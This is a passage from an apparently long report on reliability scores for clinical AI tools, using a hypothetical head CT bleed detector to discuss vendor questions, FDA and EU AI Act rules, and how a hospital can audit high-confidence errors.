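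Whether showing the score reduces the number of errors clinicians accept depends on what share of the AI's errors get high scores. In the income experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence accepted about 12 fewer of every 100 low-scoring errors but about 9 more of every 100 high-scoring ones. At those rates, people accept fewer errors in total only if less than about 57% of the errors have high scores. Clinicians may react differently, so the 57% figure is only illustrative, but hospitals can measure the share of errors with high scores before they show the score.

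### How the display could change the decision

The same information about one head CT could reach the radiologist in several forms, each with its own way of misleading her.

| Format | What she might see | What she might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "No bleeding, 91%" | Exactly nine in 100 such scans contain a bleed, even if nobody has checked the calibration |
| Label | "No bleeding, medium reliability" | "Medium" means the same to her as to the developers |
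| Warning only | "No bleeding", with no warning | Something has confirmed that the label is right |
| Set of answers | "Bleeding or no bleeding" | The two answers are equally likely |
| Record on similar cases | "Right for 6 of 8 similar scans" | The chance of a right label is exactly 75% |

Fregosi and colleagues chose labels over percentages because many people misinterpret probabilities. They did not compare the two, so their results don't show that labels work better. Labels also hide differences between predictions in the same category.

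A warning that appears only for low scores might avoid part of the main objection. In the income experiment, low scores helped people reject errors, and high scores made errors more convincing. Showing only low scores might keep the first effect without the second. But it would lose some of the benefit of high scores, which encouraged people to accept correct advice, and users may soon learn to treat a missing warning as a high score. The Stanford study of brain bleeds doesn't show which effect is larger, because no radiologists read scans with the alerts.

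A clinician who receives a set of diagnoses, such as "migraine or tension headache", could choose the one she already preferred, order a test to separate the two, or look for a third possibility. The conformal guarantee gives her no basis for choosing among these options. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that the best use of such a set is not well defined, and that it is unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays of uncertainty. The problem is greatest when her own diagnosis is outside the set, because the guarantee holds on average and may not hold for the cases in which an experienced clinician disagrees with the set.

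A record on similar cases is easier to explain than a confidence percentage, and hospitals can compute one from their own data, as with the Local Predictive Value. But the income experiment gives no firm reason to prefer the record. Both displays raised scores by similar amounts, and the researchers had selected cases in which the two agreed. The choice of display would matter most when they conflict, as they sometimes will in a hospital. For example, a tool might report 97% confidence in a label although it was right for only 15 of 20 similar patients.

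Many products show a score together with a heatmap or an explanation, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. In an early study of mammograms, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, radiologists saw the AI's certainty only in combination with a heatmap and always saw the types of help in the same order. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of the certainty display, a limitation stated in the paper. Hospitals that run their own comparison should change only the score, randomise the order of the two versions and use the same cases for both.

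The effect may also depend on the clinician's experience. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* considers young pathologists the most vulnerable to over-reliance and recommends showing them confidence measures. It adds that only a dedicated, long-term study could show how confidence scores affect their training. A trainee who checks only the slides with low scores might miss fewer cancers this year but get less practice at recognising cancers that the AI misses with high confidence.

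### What is known about patients

These experiments measured decisions about stored images, written questions, puzzles or mock prescriptions. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and most participants saw AI errors far more often than they would at work. A radiologist who sees one wrong label in 50 may stop looking at the score, or may trust it more than someone who has just seen four errors in 20 cases.

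The COMPOSER study followed real patients in emergency departments and measured sepsis deaths, and the PRAIM study followed real patients in breast cancer screening and measured cancer detection. But neither compared patients whose clinicians saw a reliability score with patients whose clinicians saw the same predictions without one.

A trial making this comparison would have to be large, because a score can change the outcome only for the few patients whose scans or records the AI or the clinician gets wrong. Suppose 3% of final head CT reports are wrong when radiologists use the CT tool alone, and adding the score would reduce this to 2.5%. A trial would need about 17,000 scans with the score and 17,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that counted deaths or disability would need many more, since most wrong reports lead to neither.

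## What to ask of a vendor, what the rules require, and how to keep checking

Without a trial showing that reliability scores help patients, a hospital has to judge a score by the vendor's test results before buying it and by how well it works on the hospital's own patients afterwards.

### Questions for the vendor

The table lists the questions a hospital should ask about a score for the head CT tool. Its numbers build on the hypothetical vendor test of 1,000 scans, in which the tool cleared 865 and missed ten bleeds.

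| Question | Satisfactory answer |
|---|---|
| What does the score claim? | "It estimates the chance that the displayed label is right." If it measures agreement, stability or resemblance instead, the vendor says so and shows how often labels are right at each score level. |
| On whose patients did you test it? | Consecutive patients at several hospitals that supplied no cases for training or for choosing thresholds, with the scanners and the prevalence of bleeding at each |
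| How well does it rank errors? | The error-detection AUROC with a 95% interval, separately for "bleeding" and "no bleeding" labels, next to the same figure for the tool's own confidence |
| How often are high-score predictions wrong? | "Of 765 cleared scans with a high score, 3 had a bleed (0.4%, 95% interval 0.1% to 1.1%). The tool missed 10 bleeds in all." |
| How does it do by subgroup? | The number of errors, and how many of them had high scores, by age, sex, ethnic group, hospital and scanner, with a list of the groups that were too small to judge |
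| How many predictions does it withhold? | The share in each group, and the tool's accuracy both without those cases and with all of them counted as errors |
| Do clinicians decide better with it? | A study in which clinicians saw the same predictions with and without the score |
| What happens when you update the model? | Notice before the change, new test results for the model and the score together, and time to run both versions side by side |
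| What can we export? | Every prediction with its score, date, scanner and software version |

A vendor's answer about high-score predictions should include both their error rate and the total number of bleeds the tool missed. An error rate of 0.4% is low, but those three errors are 30% of all missed bleeds.

The question about withheld predictions comes from a hypothetical case in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers. Two phone apps use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one has a stricter filter for poor-quality photographs. That app appears more accurate because some of the photographs it rejects are good pictures of difficult cases. Using a reliability score to withhold predictions can make a tool appear more accurate in the same way. If the CT tool answers 900 of 1,000 scans and gets 27 wrong, the vendor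 can report an accuracy of 97%. FDA suggests also calculating a worst-case accuracy, which counts every rejected case as an error and would be 87.3% here.

Updating a model can make its reliability score less useful. The new model may make different mistakes, and if it is more accurate, a larger share of the score's flags will be false alarms. In the United States, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get permission for specified changes in advance, then make them without a new application. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Kelly (2026) writes in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* that the plan should set acceptance criteria a new version must meet before release. A buyer should ask whether those criteria cover the score or only the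 model's sensitivity and specificity.

### What FDA recommends

Neither of FDA's two main guidances on this kind of software requires a reliability score for each prediction. FDA issued the one on AI-enabled devices for comment in January 2025 and still listed it as a draft in July 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, FDA's plan for the year that ended in September, puts the final version on its B-list. Even a final version would not bind manufacturers, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

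The draft deals with uncertainty in two ways, but a clinician cannot use either to tell whether a particular prediction is right. FDA recommends that "all performance estimates should be provided with confidence intervals". These intervals describe average performance. If a test estimates sensitivity at 84%, with an interval from 82.9% to 85%, the interval shows how precisely the test measured sensitivity, and it is the same for every patient.

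FDA also calls information on "the uncertainty of device outputs" important, because it helps the agency's reviewers interpret those outputs. It suggests measuring this uncertainty by repeating a measurement on the same patient, with either the same operator and device or different ones. Such studies test whether a result is stable, but a stable result can still be wrong.

The FDA's example of a completed model card, which is a short summary of a device for its users, describes software that screens heart tracings for "Disease X". The software reports that the disease is present, that it is unlikely, or that the tracing failed a quality check. The card gives sensitivity, specificity and predictive values from a study of 25,000 patients, but the software does not display a confidence level for each patient's result.

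If a vendor chooses to display a score, FDA's draft also recommends that the labelling explain "any additional metrics or visualizations used to add context to the model output". Where users can choose between operating points, the labelling should give the performance at each one and explain how to see which is in use. FDA also warns that displays meant to explain a model can seriously mislead users if badly designed, and it recommends testing the displays. A buyer can ask for the test results.

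The other guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, has been final since January 2026 and sets out which software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. Software that analyses medical images is always a device, so the CT tool is one. For software that uses only health records, FDA oversight can depend on how soon the predicted event would happen. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and one blood test, if it meets the other criteria. A program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains under FDA oversight, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning behind an urgent warning.

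Software outside the definition must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. FDA recommends that the output include relevant patient information and "other knowns/unknowns", such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". Neither guidance contains anything closer to a warning about a single prediction. A doctor might learn that a potassium result was missing, but not how often predictions without it are wrong. Predictions based on complete records can also be wrong, and would carry no such warning. Because FDA does not review this software before sale, the hospital's own test may be the only independent one.

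### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. According to Kelly's summary, Article 13 requires providers to give users the information they need to interpret a system's output and use it properly. Article 15 requires systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers must declare the accuracy they measured. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

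A good reliability score could help a vendor meet Articles 13 and 14, but neither they nor Article 15 requires one. The accuracy declared under Article 15 is an average over many patients.

The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). In the European Commission's original proposal, the later date was for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

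EU and US rules also differ on monitoring after sale. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices it clears as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The commercial bleed detector in the Stanford study was cleared this way. FDA may require a plan for a new type of device or make one a condition of approval for the riskiest devices. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but a silent failure can be reported only if someone discovers it.

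### Two proposals for stronger requirements

In a May 2026 policy brief, Fang and colleagues argue that monitoring "cannot rest solely with individual institutions", because healthcare providers' adoption of AI is fragmented. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring "as a condition of deployment". A vendor with several products would designate at least one core system to hold all of them to the same standards. Since vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work, an independent body might have to oversee the monitoring.

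Fang and colleagues suggest that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is already developing for AI. The college's existing programme accredits imaging facilities. If the new process works the same way, it would influence vendors indirectly, by giving facilities that need accreditation a reason to prefer products that come with monitoring.

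The brief does not propose a minimum standard for monitoring, so a vendor could comply with a monitor that misses most errors. The researchers' own monitor for brain bleeds flagged only about a fifth of the primary model's errors.

Kelly proposes that health systems ask vendors for three explicit promises, each with evidence and consequences. The first, the "reliability promise", is that the system's probabilities will match what happens to patients, its high-confidence predictions will usually be right, and its uncertainty will be visible. The second states which patients the system is intended for and how it performs in subgroups. The third is that the system will become less confident, or hand the case to a person, when new patients differ from those in the training data.

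For the reliability promise, the vendor supplies performance figures, the expected calibration error and a plot of stated against observed probabilities. The health system's governance team and clinical safety officer verify them every year and after a model update or a change in the patient population. If the results are materially worse than at deployment, the vendor may have to recalibrate or retrain the model, or the hospital may suspend it. Kelly describes these promises as a professional agreement that does not settle legal liability.

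Hospitals could write the proposed procedure into a purchase contract, but the proposal's evidence leaves out error ranking, which can be poor even when calibration is perfect. Hospitals should therefore also demand the error-detection AUROC and the number of errors that received high scores.

If the promise is checked by comparing later results with those at deployment, a score that was poor at the start can stay equally poor without breaking it. Kelly notes that many of the measures have no accepted threshold. A hospital can still set its own minimum standard before signing, such as no more than one missed bleed per 200 scans cleared with a high score.

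### Cost, labelled data and false reassurance

Both proposals require labelled cases, which are expensive. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor needs a separate labelled dataset for each clinical use. A monitor for brain bleeds, for example, would not work for a tool that detects blood clots in the lung. They also acknowledge that hospitals with little computing power or few people to label scans may not be able to adopt the monitor. Labelled cases may also be scarce for Kelly's subgroup evidence, since a hospital may have very few patients who share a particular age, sex and ethnic group.

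A strict requirement could therefore favour large hospitals and large vendors. Smaller hospitals could pool their cases, or begin with an audit that needs only a radiologist's time. At five minutes per scan, reading 150 extra scans takes 12.5 hours a month.

False reassurance is harder to prevent. Fang and colleagues write that physicians are more likely to use an AI's output when it comes with clear confidence information. A certificate for a weak score could make clinicians rely on the tool more without helping them find its errors. A small audit can have the same effect if the hospital reports only a pass. If the hospital also published how many high-score predictions readers checked and what errors they found, clinicians could see how little a clean result may prove.

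### Why the audit must include high scores

Radiologists reread flagged scans anyway, so a hospital soon learns how many flags were right. Silent failures have high scores, so they are not among the flagged scans. To find them, the hospital also has to send a random sample of high-score scans for a second reading. If radiologists choose scans that look odd to them, they will tend to leave out the subtle bleeds that both they and the tool miss.

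Suppose a hospital runs the CT tool on 2,000 scans a month. The tool clears 1,700 of them, and the score flags 200 of those. Each day the hospital draws five of the roughly 50 cleared scans with high scores and mixes them with the flagged ones. A second radiologist reads them all without seeing the tool's label or score. The hospital draws the sample daily so that a patient with a missed bleed can still get treatment.

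| Cleared scans in one month | Flagged | High score |
|---|---|---|
| All scans | 200 | 1,500 |
| Scans given a second reading | 200 | 150 |
| Bleeds found | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated bleeds in the whole group | 10 | 10 |

The readers checked one in ten of the high-score scans, so the one missed bleed they found there represents about ten. Adding the ten found among the flagged scans, the tool missed an estimated 20 bleeds. A hospital that examined only the flagged scans would know of just ten and might conclude that every missed bleed had been flagged.

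Adding the two columns without adjusting for the sampling would give the wrong error rate. The readers found 11 bleeds in the 350 scans they reread, or 3.1%, but the estimate for all 1,700 cleared scans is 20 bleeds, or 1.2%. The raw figure is too high because flagged scans make up more than half of the reread scans but only 12% of the cleared scans.

An estimate based on one bleed in 150 scans is also very imprecise. The 95% interval for the number of silent failures that month runs from 1 to about 55. If the next five months are similar, the hospital will have found 6 bleeds in 900 high-score scans, and the six-month estimate will be 60 silent failures, with an interval from about 22 to 130.

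The hospital can use the same readings to track calibration. Suppose the tool's average probability of bleeding was 5% for flagged scans and 0.3% for high-score scans. Over six months, it would have predicted 60 bleeds among the 1,200 flagged scans and 27 among the 9,000 high-score scans. The readers found 60 among the flagged scans, as predicted. The estimate of 60 for the high-score scans is more than double the prediction, but 27 lies within the estimate's interval, so the hospital can't yet conclude that the tool is overconfident about these scans.

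The hospital should decide in advance what result would trigger an investigation. In the vendor's test, 0.4% of cleared scans with high scores had a bleed. If that rate holds at the hospital, a monthly sample of 150 will contain three or more bleeds about once every four years. Three bleeds in a month would therefore be a reasonable trigger. But if the rate tripled, the hospital would need about four months on average to reach the trigger. With a larger sample, the hospital would detect the change sooner, but reading the scans would take more time.

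### Flag rates and changes at the hospital

The hospital can track the share of flagged scans every day without any second readings. In a typical month the score flags 200 of 1,700 cleared scans, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 26, so a rise to 340 means something has changed. If 400 of the scans came from a new scanner and the score flagged 187 of them (47%), while the rate for the other scanners was still 12%, the hospital would know to check the new scanner.

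A steady flag rate is much weaker evidence. The tool could begin to miss more bleeds with high confidence, and the number of flags would stay the same. A fall in flags might mean that the tool had become more accurate or more confident in its errors, and only second readings can show which.

FDA lists other changes manufacturers should watch for, including shifts in patient demographics or prevalence, missing or duplicated data, and changes in user behaviour. Behaviour matters for the audit because radiologists who come to trust high scores may read high-scoring scans faster. They would then report fewer of the tool's mistakes, and its record would seem to improve.

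After a change in scanner or patient population, the hospital should retest the score on the affected patients without waiting for the monthly sample to accumulate enough of them. If a new scanner produces a tenth of all scans, only about 15 of the 150 sampled scans will come from it. The hospital could reread every cleared scan from that scanner until it has enough for a separate estimate. It should do the same for children if it opens a children's trauma unit.

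After a software update, the hospital can compare the old and new versions by running both on the same scans and reading only those they label differently. If they disagree on 40 of 2,000 scans, reading those 40 shows which version makes fewer errors, because on every other scan both are right or both are wrong. Those readings are not enough to test the reliability score, which may have changed on scans where both versions make the same mistake. The hospital has to start a new series of high-score samples for the new version, because the earlier readings tested a score it no longer uses.
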